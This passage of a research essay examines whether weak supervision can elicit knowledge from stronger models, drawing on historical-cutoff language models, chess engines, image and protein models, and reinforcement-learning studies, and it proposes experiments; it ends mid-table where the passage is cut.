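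An experiment in astronomy comes closer to the case of a mistaken consensus. De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, trained a 110-million-parameter model on general English texts with astronomy removed, then fine-tuned it mainly on works from before Copernicus, with references to the Earth orbiting the Sun removed. The model mentioned the Earth moving in 5.7% of its outputs. One otherwise confused passage included the words "the whole earth moves on its axis".

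But the same model mentioned the Earth's motion more often, in 8.3% of outputs, before it was given any of the old astronomy, so the idea probably did not come from reasoning about ancient observations. The general texts included fairly recent books, and De Bernardis cannot guarantee that filtering removed every indirect reference. Even without leakage, an occasional true sentence in confused text does not show that a model can judge better than the experts of the period.

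None of these studies used past experts' verdicts as labels, so weak supervision remains untested here too.

### How later knowledge gets in

Leakage is as much a danger here as in back-tests of forecasts. A model trained on historical text might reject an old mistake only because its training data included a modern footnote correcting it.

An earlier, smaller version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The current version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues attribute such errors to imperfect filtering. The possible causes they list include misdated modern documents and introductions or footnotes added later to old books.

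Luo, Shinnick and colleagues found that TypewriterLM's training data leaked information about the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Library records sometimes date a journal by the year of its first issue, so volumes published long after 1913 passed the filter. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a description of one version of GPT-1900, mentions that the standard version includes some data from after 1900.

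The leakage rates in the table are low, but the test probably misses a lot of leakage. A model that recalls only a few per cent of the events it was supposed to learn about would also fail to recall most of those that leaked. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues warn that their test would not detect modern social values either.

Even converting old books into digital text can add modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues found that conventional scanning software makes so many errors that models learn from its output only 30% as efficiently as from human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised efficiency to about 70%. Newer AI-based software is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

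Training a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern influences. Talkie's developers used Claude models to judge its answers and produce practice conversations, and they accept that this gave it some modern habits. For TypewriterLM, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues restricted training answers to words from a historical source passage, plus common function words. A test of true-or-false judgements could avoid most of this problem because it needs only labelled statements, not conversational training.

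### A test with past experts as supervisors

The experiment could follow the same design as the one with crowd forecasts:

1. Collect a broad sample of claims that experts at the cutoff date accepted or rejected, and mark which of their verdicts were wrong. The sample should include many correct verdicts, or a model could succeed by always contradicting the experts.
2. Fine-tune the student on the experts' verdicts and the ceiling copy on the correct ones.
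3. Test both copies on claims from fields that were not in the training set, and calculate their disagreement scores.

Many past mistakes would be unsuitable as test cases because they were reasonable at the time. If the available evidence favoured the wrong answer, a truthful model should give that answer too. The useful cases are those where evidence for the right answer had been published but most experts had not accepted it. A high disagreement score for the ceiling copy would suggest that the model could use such evidence, provided that no corrections had leaked into its training text.

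A family of models with different cutoffs would help detect leaks. Suppose that in the 1920s experts corrected a mistake. If a model with a 1913 cutoff rejects the mistake just as firmly as one with a 1946 cutoff, researchers should check whether the earlier model's training data contains the correction. The questions should also be in the language of the period. On a commonsense test, rewriting modern questions in older prose raised TypewriterLM's accuracy from 36% to 40% and lowered a modern model's accuracy from 66% to 54%.

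The current models are probably too weak for the experiment. Talkie gets just over half of the easy school science questions right, so it is unlikely to judge a scientific dispute better than the specialists of 1930. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Even that model might not outperform the experts of the time.

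According to Levine and colleagues, DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis has suggested the much harder test of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be strong evidence that models can go well beyond what people have written. But physicists could check the theory without trusting the model, so the test would not show whether training on people's mistaken labels stops a model from giving correct answers it has learned.

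### Can ensembles or easy questions exclude the wrong concept?

Optimists reply to the failures of individual probes with Collin Burns's 2022 argument that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and identify the right one. If this is correct, a few reliable labels would be enough to identify it. Each well-chosen yes-or-no question can rule out half of the remaining candidates, so ten could in principle reduce about 1,000 candidates to one.

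Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few candidates. A model can better predict internet text if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and any of these sets of beliefs may be as consistent as the truth.

Canavan and colleagues tested two versions of the reply. One combined up to 256 probes, in the hope that some would detect the right concept even if the most prominent one was wrong. The other used labels from an easy task, judging statements about which of two numbers is larger. They also tried both together, giving more weight to probes that did well on the easy task.

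Combining PCA probes solved the problem with political leaning but not the similar problem with toxic comments. Probes trained only on the number comparisons solved neither.

The quirky models are better evidence for training on easy labels, since the best probe, trained only on easy questions, recovered three-quarters of the gap on hard ones. Success required a probe that did not copy the model's output, and easy labels were enough to train one.

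Questions that most people get wrong may not be enough to rule out that the elicited answers reflect human belief, which agrees with the truth on every easy question. Labels for well-known misconceptions would rule out a simulator of the average person, but not of a well-informed one. For that, researchers need questions that even well-informed people get wrong, and they can label those correctly only after somebody has discovered the mistake.

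## Systems whose skill did not come from human examples

The best chess engines play far better than any person, so researchers can use them to find positions that most people misjudge, without waiting for someone to discover the mistake. Anyone who doubts an engine's evaluation can play the position out. Some of these engines learned only by playing against themselves. Other narrow systems learn from photographs, protein sequences or DNA, and measurements can settle many of the questions people ask about that data.

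These systems have had little or no chance of pretraining leakage. If weak labels work about as well on them as on language models, then elicitation doesn't depend on demonstrations in human text. No experiment has yet combined everything this test needs. A 2023 image experiment used weak labels to elicit a skill that people also have, while studies of chess engines examined superhuman skill without using weak labels.

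### Image models trained without labels

In the image experiment by Burns and colleagues, the weak supervisor AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that trains a network to produce similar outputs for different versions of the same picture. Burns and colleagues left these networks unchanged and trained probes on their activations to reproduce AlexNet's labels. They scored the probes on 10,000 other photographs.

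| Student network | AlexNet's accuracy (%) | Student's accuracy (%) | Ceiling (%) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 0.42 |

Since the networks never changed, they must have learned to separate the categories before anyone gave them a label, which makes this the clearest case of elicitation among the 2023 experiments. The students recovered about half the gap, about as much as GPT-4 typically did on the language tasks, where leakage was likely. But two students on one dataset are too little evidence to tell how much leakage added to the language results.

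The stronger network gained more points but recovered a smaller share of its gap. Optimists who expect elicitation to become easier with capability would have predicted a larger share, though the two networks also differ in design.

The experiment does not test superhuman knowledge, because people chose the categories and supplied the correct labels. They also took the photographs, usually with the object in plain view, which may have made the categories easy for DINO to find. AlexNet was also a fairly informative supervisor, since it was right more than half the time, while guessing among 1,000 categories would be right 0.1% of the time. People may be much less reliable supervisors on things that only a model has detected.

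### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, developed by DeepMind, reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The network starts with random settings and improves in a loop:

1. The system plays games against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulations of how play might continue, guided by the network.
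2. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that this search favoured and the results of the games.
3. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

The search finds better moves than the network does alone, so each round gives the network better moves to learn from. The training loop does not reward play or reasoning for resembling a person's.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether the network had developed human chess concepts despite training without human games. They took positions from 100,000 recorded human games and trained probes to predict features of each position from the network's activations. Some features came from the hand-written scoring rules of Stockfish 8, an older chess engine. The team programmed 116 others, such as whether a player has a pinned pawn.

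Many of the probes worked. In the 2021 preprint, McGrath and colleagues report that the probe for Stockfish's overall score explained more than 75% of its variation. The relative piece values inferred from the network's own estimates of who would win also settled close to those in chess books. A network can therefore arrive at human concepts without learning from human examples, which supports the optimistic premise that capable models represent what their overseers care about.

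AlphaZero's activations matched human concepts only partially. A few concepts, mostly about pawns, were hard or impossible to read out. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to predict from the activations as AlphaZero improved, then harder as it improved further. When McGrath and colleagues broke the activations down into components without using human concepts, most components in later layers remained unexplained. They also caution that a successful probe may have detected something that merely accompanies the concept.

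Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a different kind of engine, one that plays at grandmaster level without search. Probes recognized concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50% to 65% in deep ones, where guessing would score 50%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model's representations become alien as it optimizes for winning. A simpler explanation is that later layers no longer need the information because earlier ones have already used it, as McGrath and colleagues suggest for some of AlphaZero's concepts. Either way, human labels may give access to only part of what a network computes, so researchers should try probes at several depths.

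One of McGrath and colleagues' results looks like weak-to-strong generalization, although they don't describe it that way. They examined the test positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In 12 of these, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's scoring rules don't account for the capture because its search handles exchanges separately. The AlphaZero network apparently does account for it, so the probe was probably more accurate than the scores it was trained to predict. But nobody checked these positions against the results of play, and 12 extreme cases reveal little about the probe's average accuracy.

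### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Probes for human concepts can't find ideas that people don't have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas by using AlphaZero's own search instead of human labels.

They treat a concept as a direction in the network's activations, written as a list of numbers v. Multiplying v by the activations z and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. In a given position, AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play to others. Schut and colleagues find the v with the smallest total size for which

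v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the activations after t moves of a worse one. Keeping the total small sets most of the numbers in v to zero, which makes v more likely to capture a single idea. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by avoiding something.

This procedure produces many directions, most of them useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues narrowed them down as follows:

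- **Late learning:** They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
- **Teachability:** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. It had to improve more than it did after training on random positions.
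- **Novelty:** They tried to reconstruct each direction from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games, and again from those in grandmasters' games. They kept the direction only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match.

The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest. At those rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would remain.

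The novelty filter is the weakest part of the argument that these concepts were new. It compares samples of AlphaZero's games and human games as AlphaZero's network represents them, so it could count an idea as new when grandmasters know it but it seldom appears in recorded play. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from human games in 7,857, a difference of only about 5%.

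Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Each first attempted puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
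| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which invited Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. AlphaZero can then give up its queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six and still come out better, although the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

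The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues give the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because the results they report for the 13 concepts imply one of at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be pure luck, but its size is very uncertain.

It is also unclear whether the grandmasters learned the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. They describe no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, which would have helped separate the two explanations. They did make a similar comparison when teaching the earlier version of AlphaZero, and training on the concept worked better than training on random positions.

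### Could anyone have labelled these concepts in advance?

People almost certainly could not have labelled examples of the chess concepts that Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero. World champions at first found only a quarter of the moves, and nobody had a name for the ideas behind them. Even afterwards, Schut and colleagues could describe one concept only roughly, as manoeuvres that span the whole board. If elicitation required such labels, it would have failed here.

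But people can ask a question whose answer depends on a concept they don't recognize. An amateur can say which side seems to be winning, and the engine's answer to the same question draws on everything it has learned, including ideas the amateur has never heard of. Weak-to-strong training needs labels only for the question. The AlphaZero studies are therefore compatible with this training working, and they suggest some superhuman knowledge is stored in a form a simple probe could read.

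These results don't show that a probe trained on human labels would find that knowledge. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, a forum post, connects this work with Collin Burns's argument that unsupervised methods should scale to superhuman systems. But in chess, the engine's search had already separated good lines of play from bad ones, and the search's accuracy came from the results of millions of games. A language model has no comparable procedure for separating true answers from false ones on unsettled questions.

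People can also learn superhuman ideas just by watching. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human Go players improved after AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, showed them unconventional moves. Players trusted those moves because they won games, but elicitation matters most when people have no such record to rely on.

### What researchers have read out of biological models

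Outside games, the best-known attempt concerns Alzheimer's disease. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* describes a model of human DNA and the chemical marks on it, and uses it to detect the disease from DNA fragments in the blood. The interpretability company Goodfire found that the model relied heavily on fragment length. A simple classifier that used only fragment length ranked a random patient above a random person without the disease 78% of the time.

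The link is biologically plausible because, according to the biotechnology news outlet GEN, the fragments partly reflect how cells died. Goodfire reports on its *Life Sciences* page that the simple classifier also worked on a separate group of patients. This is a useful check, but Goodfire also made the original finding, and the check doesn't explain why the disease would change fragment length. No laboratory experiment seems to have confirmed a biological discovery that researchers first read out of a model in this way.

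The case is also hard to use as evidence about weak supervision. The model may have learned the importance of fragment length from the patients' diagnoses rather than from pretraining. And if the scores treat those diagnoses as correct, a model that spots a misdiagnosis loses points. Autopsies could provide a better test. If a model trained on doctors' diagnoses agreed with the autopsy in cases where the doctor had been wrong, it would have done better than its supervisors on a question that nobody could settle at the time.

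A search for new knowledge in a protein model can easily turn up only what is already known. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses 16,384 features extracted from a 6-billion-parameter protein model. Agents based on GPT-5 described each feature in biological terms, for example as a binding site or a type of structure. Some features might correspond to something biologists haven't discovered, but GPT-5 learned its biology from people, so it would probably describe such a feature as the nearest familiar thing.

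### An experiment with amateur chess players

A chess engine would let researchers combine weak human labels with a skill that didn't come from people. Nobody seems to have tried this, although the materials are free. According to *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023), the open-source project Leela Chess Zero has released networks trained by self-play, including a family with AlphaZero's design and versions saved during training. The experiment could work like this:

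1. Show amateur players a few thousand positions in which one side is winning, and ask them which side it is. They get no help from an engine.
2. Train a probe on a Leela network's activations to predict the amateurs' answers, and leave the network itself unchanged. This probe is the student.
3. Train a second probe on the correct answers to provide the ceiling.
4. Train a third probe on the amateurs' answers using only the locations of the pieces, without the network.
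5. Test all three on new positions, and report separately how they do where most amateurs were wrong.

The third probe shows how much a student could learn from the amateurs' answers alone. If this probe did as well as the student, the network would have contributed nothing. Repeating the experiment on earlier versions of Leela would be another check, because a student that uses the engine's skill should improve as the engine does.

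A longer search by the same engine is a convenient source of correct answers, but it could share the network's blind spots. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) demonstrates the problem in Connect Four and Chomp, which are simple enough for a computer to work out perfect play. Agents built like AlphaZero played both games well overall but missed moves that perfect play required. Databases list the result of perfect play for chess positions with up to seven pieces. For positions with more pieces, researchers could use a different engine or play each position out many times.

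Suppose the amateurs judge 70% of the positions correctly and the ceiling probe judges 90% correctly. On the optimistic reading, the student should recover roughly as much of that gap as language models do on ordinary tasks. Recovering half would bring it to 80%. The student should also recognize sound sacrifices that the amateurs mistake for blunders. If elicitation depends on human demonstrations, as in the leakage argument, the student should stay close to 70%, because Leela's training included none.

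A probe could also score low because it learned the amateurs' mistakes. Amateurs rely heavily on counting pieces, and McGrath and colleagues found that a probe can read the difference in material from a trained network. If a piece count matched 85% of the amateurs' answers and a perfect evaluation matched only 70%, a probe trained on enough of those answers would lean towards the piece count. The result would then depend on how predictable human errors are, just as the 2023 results depended on how predictable the artificial supervisors' errors were.

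Those experiments also suggest that labels reliable only on easy positions may be of limited help. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned language models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers, the models improved on average but not on the hardest puzzles.

The chess experiment would test the leakage argument much better than it would test the worry about human simulators. Leela wasn't trained on text about people and doesn't seem to represent how amateurs think. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), a strong version of Leela chose the same move as human players about 40% of the time, whether they were weak, average or good amateurs. A future language model would know far more about its supervisors. A student that beat the amateurs would therefore be evidence against leakage as the explanation for earlier successes, but models that understand people well might still imitate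 them.

Researchers could deliberately give a copy of Leela that understanding by training it to predict both amateurs' moves and good moves, and then repeat the experiment on both versions. If the student probe did much worse on the copy, the difference would measure how much a ready-made model of human judgement harms the probe's performance. Existing language models don't allow such a clean comparison, because all of them were trained on huge amounts of human opinion.

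Using Leela also relaxes one condition for a test that could separate the two readings. The ceiling normally has to exceed the best human performance, because a student might reproduce expert behavior described in its training data. Leela did not learn from human examples, so its ceiling only needs to be well above the amateurs' performance. This helps because AlphaZero-style systems are superhuman when their networks are combined with search, but a probe reads only the network, which may not be superhuman by itself.

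### Do results from chess carry over to general models?

Chess is an unusually favourable case in one respect, because the network is trained to predict who will win, which is also what researchers want to elicit. The right concept should therefore be very salient in the network. A language model is pretrained to predict what people write, and truth matters only as far as it helps with that. Success in chess would therefore be weaker evidence for optimism about language models than the same PGR on a question the model was never trained to answer.

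Chess is harder than usual in another respect, because Leela has no language and the labels alone have to specify the task. Researchers can ask a language model a question in plain words, whose meaning it has learned from human text. If the student probe failed, an optimist could reasonably say that a few words of instruction would have helped.

The DINO experiment partly addresses the first difference, because DINO's training never rewarded it for naming objects, and training it on AlexNet's labels still worked. But people can already name those objects. A protein model could combine a skill that people lack with a training goal that doesn't include the answer. It learns by predicting sequences, as a language model does, but its sequences come from living things rather than writers. GPT-5's descriptions linked 1,189 of the ESMC features to the reactions that enzymes speed up, so information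 about enzyme function seems fairly easy to read from that model.

Biologists could guess what several thousand unstudied enzymes do, and researchers could train a probe of a protein model on those guesses before laboratory tests showed which were right. If the probe was often right about enzymes that the biologists had misjudged, weak human labels would have elicited knowledge that people had not written down. The laboratory work would be expensive. This experiment would also leave the human simulator untested, because a protein model contains as little information about biologists' opinions as Leela does about amateurs.

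## Skills learned by reinforcement learning

Unlike Leela and the protein models, leading language models learn first from human writing, then gain much of their ability in mathematics and programming from reinforcement learning. The language models in the 2023 experiments had only been pretrained, so those results can't show whether weak labels also elicit skills learned by reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues suspected that such skills would be harder to elicit.

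Which reading is right depends partly on what reinforcement learning does to a model. Some researchers think it mostly makes the model more likely to give good answers it could already produce. Others think it can build new abilities.

### Training on automatically checked answers

Much of this training uses problems whose answers a program can check. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the model's code on a set of tests. Nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy. One widely used algorithm, GRPO, works like this:

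1. The model makes several attempts at a problem.
2. The checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the attempt's "advantage".
4. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

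If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.7, and each failed one about −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the problem, although the hardest problems are where it most needs to improve. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts will have at least one success in about 8% of groups of eight, and a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will have one in fewer than 0.1%.

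### Base models catch up when they get many attempts

To find out whether training adds abilities, researchers compare the trained model with the base model it started from and give both many attempts at each problem. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p each time,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

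A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. The next table shows an invented example with two problems.

| Model | Chance of solving problem A | Chance of solving problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made this model far more useful, but has also cost it the ability to solve problem B.

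Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They tested the models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the maths benchmark Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made correct solutions more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning.

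Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Passing a full set of programming tests by luck is nearly impossible. In mathematics, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

Cai and colleagues later found much the same with five base models, whose average pass@256 fell by 0.5 percentage points after ordinary reinforcement learning. Their own method raised it by 9.8 points over the base models. Before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of its ability. But a teacher supplied those solutions, so the gain doesn't show that reinforcement learning finds new methods on its own.

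A high pass@256 is also weaker evidence of latent knowledge than it may seem, because the checker picks the one correct answer out of 256 and the base model might not have been able to do so itself. The optimistic reading requires the model to represent which answer is right, and occasionally producing the right answer doesn't show that it does.

### New skills from combining old ones

The most direct reply to Yue and colleagues uses an artificial task. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.1 8B a set of 25 functions that change a piece of text, for example by removing the vowels or reversing it. The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16", so the model could not have learned what each name meant from pretraining. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems that apply two functions in turn. If one function removes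 vowels and the next reverses the text, "planet" becomes "plnt" and then "tnlp".

Reinforcement learning improved the model's accuracy on chains of functions that were longer than any it had practised and made of functions not used in that training. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three functions and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. When the model practised only single functions, reinforcement learning left its accuracy on these longer chains close to zero. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to two-function problems never raised its accuracy on three-function chains above 2.6%.

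Extra attempts did not help the base model catch up on this task. With five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan, Chen and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found only sharpening, meaning more frequent correct answers, because they used benchmarks on which base models could already succeed. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a number puzzle, where accuracy on three-number problems was 35% with the training on combined text functions and 17% without it.

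It is less clear that the model learned something it had never seen people do. Llama's training data presumably included much code in which one function's output goes into another. More than half of the base model's mistakes came from ignoring the combination altogether. Reinforcement learning may have taught it to apply a familiar idea to unfamiliar functions.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this uncertainty by using a model whose pretraining data is fully known. The model learned from sequences of simple steps, each replacing one string of symbols with another. It was then trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. Afterwards it solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts, partly by merging several steps into one valid shortcut. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*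 (2026), which uses the same kind of task, notes that the pretraining data did not include these shortcuts. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can create a skill nobody demonstrated, though in a very simple setting.

Other experiments show how easily the process fails:

- In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts brought no improvement unless the model had already learned from two-part examples.
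- In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% on chains of four text functions. Models that first learned from worked combinations reached 40% to 48%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to between 50% and 61%.
- *OMEGA* (2025) reports strong gains on separate maths skills but accuracy near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

The first two results seem to contradict those of Yuan, Chen and colleagues, and *Select and Improve* acknowledges the tension. The most likely explanation is that training has nothing to reinforce when every attempt in a group fails. A model that knows each function will sometimes get a two-function problem right, but it will almost never get a four-function problem right by chance.

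Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, generalizes this explanation, arguing that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it can do every step but rarely puts them together, training can teach the combination, as long as some complete solutions turn up. If it can't do the steps, it usually needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some versions that performed every step reliably still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training.

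This account fits most of the evidence, including the results of Yue and colleagues, whose base models could already solve most of the problems. Longer training might also lead to different results, since Cai and colleagues cite work in which long, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended the range of problems a model could solve. The experiments described here used fairly small models, so they provide little evidence about how much of a leading system's ability is new.

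### Why the source of a skill might matter for elicitation

If reinforcement learning only sharpens skills a model learned in pretraining, weak labels should work about as well afterwards as before. This is consistent with both the optimistic and pessimistic readings, so a task on which the model was only sharpened can't separate them.

The readings differ on skills the model learned by reinforcement learning. According to the leakage argument, weak labels work by moving the model towards something it has seen people do. For a skill that nobody demonstrated, the nearest such behaviour would be what the model could do before reinforcement learning. On the optimistic reading, it doesn't matter where a skill came from, as long as the model represents the right answer and training picks it out easily.

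Skills learned by reinforcement learning are not necessarily hard to elicit. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and researchers could still use simple probes to read many chess concepts from its network. Skills from pretraining can also become less accessible, since models tuned for conversation did worse at predicting neuroscience results. Testing whether reinforcement learning makes skills harder to elicit would require an experiment that measures elicitation before and after training.

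### Weak supervision of reasoning

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest weak-to-strong experiment on reasoning. The weak supervisors were small models trained with reinforcement learning. They wrote full solutions to maths problems, and larger models without reinforcement learning learned to imitate these solutions. The strong ceiling was the larger model after its own reinforcement learning.

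One student had 7 billion parameters. It scored 60.2% on a set of competition problems before training, and its ceiling was 80.2%.

| Supervisor's size (billion parameters) | Supervisor's score (%) | Solutions used for training | Student's score (%) | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32.2 | All | 52.0 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 32.2 | Only those with correct answers | 69.2 | 77% |
| 1.5 | 59.0 | All | 71.2 | 58% |
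| 1.5 | 59.0 | Only those with correct answers | 79.0 | 94% |

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues emphasize the 94% recovery, but that result required knowing the correct answers. Without them, the same supervisor's solutions recovered 58% of the gap. The first row shows that the measure can be misleading, because the student recovered 41% of the gap even though it finished 8 points below its starting score.

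The student had no reinforcement learning, so most of the skill it recovered probably came from pretraining. It may also have copied habits its supervisor had learned through reinforcement learning, such as working through a problem at length. The experiment shows that a weak supervisor can partly replace reinforcement learning, but it doesn't test whether one can draw out skills that reinforcement learning has added.

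Flawed supervision can also come from the reward. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the correct answers used to grade the model with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models, which were pretrained on a lot of mathematics and science, kept improving in those subjects with up to 70% of the answers wrong. Once half the answers were wrong, results suffered for the Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text, and for the Llama models in mathematics and science.

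The team then trained a small Llama model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. After that, it too improved with 70% of the answers wrong. The same fine-tuning without the extra text did not produce this improvement. The model's gains under poor supervision therefore depended heavily on pretraining, as the leakage argument would predict. But the extra text could have taught the model mathematics as well as making its knowledge easier to elicit.

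Yao, Wang and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment on saved versions of Pythia and OLMo and reached a similar conclusion about pretraining. Their students had about 7 billion parameters and their supervisors about 1 billion, and the task was to predict which reply people would find more helpful or harmless. The first 15 or so of the 154 Pythia versions failed to beat the supervisor. A probe's accuracy on a version's activations predicted well how much that version would learn from weak labels, and did so better than how well the version modeled text. In one setting, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation.

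The skill in that study came entirely from pretraining, because none of the versions had gone through reinforcement learning. Yao, Wang and colleagues leave mathematics and programming to future work.

### Passing on what reinforcement learning changed

A July 2026 paper used students that already reasoned well. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, ran reinforcement learning on a small model and passed on only the change it caused. For each possible next token in the student's own solutions, they calculated

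shift = log(probability after reinforcement learning) − log(probability before)

If reinforcement learning raised the small model's probability for a token from 10% to 20%, the shift is about +0.69, and the reverse change gives about −0.69. The student's training favours tokens with a positive shift, while a penalty keeps the student close to its starting point.

Reinforcement learning had raised the small model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, from 28.5% to 51.3%. A student with 7 billion parameters started at 56.7%, and this method raised its score to 63.1%. When the student instead learned to imitate the small model directly, its score fell to about 50%. Another student's score rose from 72.5% to 77.6%.

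The recovered skill in this experiment has several sources. The direction of improvement came from the small model's reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter student's ability to benefit came from its own pretraining and from learning to copy solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. The experiment can't separate these contributions. It also doesn't test the effect of people's mistaken labels, because the small model learned from a checker and the supervision therefore started from correct answers.

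*SwS* (2025) comes closer to that situation. A generally weaker teacher supplied the answers to new maths problems, and a student that had already completed a first stage of training still improved through reinforcement learning on them. However, the method discards problems on which the student and teacher consistently disagree, and those problems would show whether the student copies a mistaken teacher.

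### Following one model through reinforcement learning

None of these studies tracks whether weak labels keep working as reinforcement learning adds to a model's skill. The study of Pythia and OLMo offers a template for an experiment that would:

1. Take an open pretrained model, train it by reinforcement learning on automatically checked problems, and save versions along the way.
2. Choose some tasks on which the model improved and others on which it did not. Turn both kinds into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer is correct.
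3. Have a weak supervisor label the questions once, and use the same labels for every version.
4. Train one copy of each saved version on correct labels to measure the ceiling, and another on the weak labels.
5. Calculate PGR for each version, separately for the two kinds of task.

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time. The numbers below are invented scores for the tasks that improved.

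| Steps of reinforcement learning | Ceiling (%) | Student on the optimistic reading (%) | PGR | Student on the pessimistic reading (%) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
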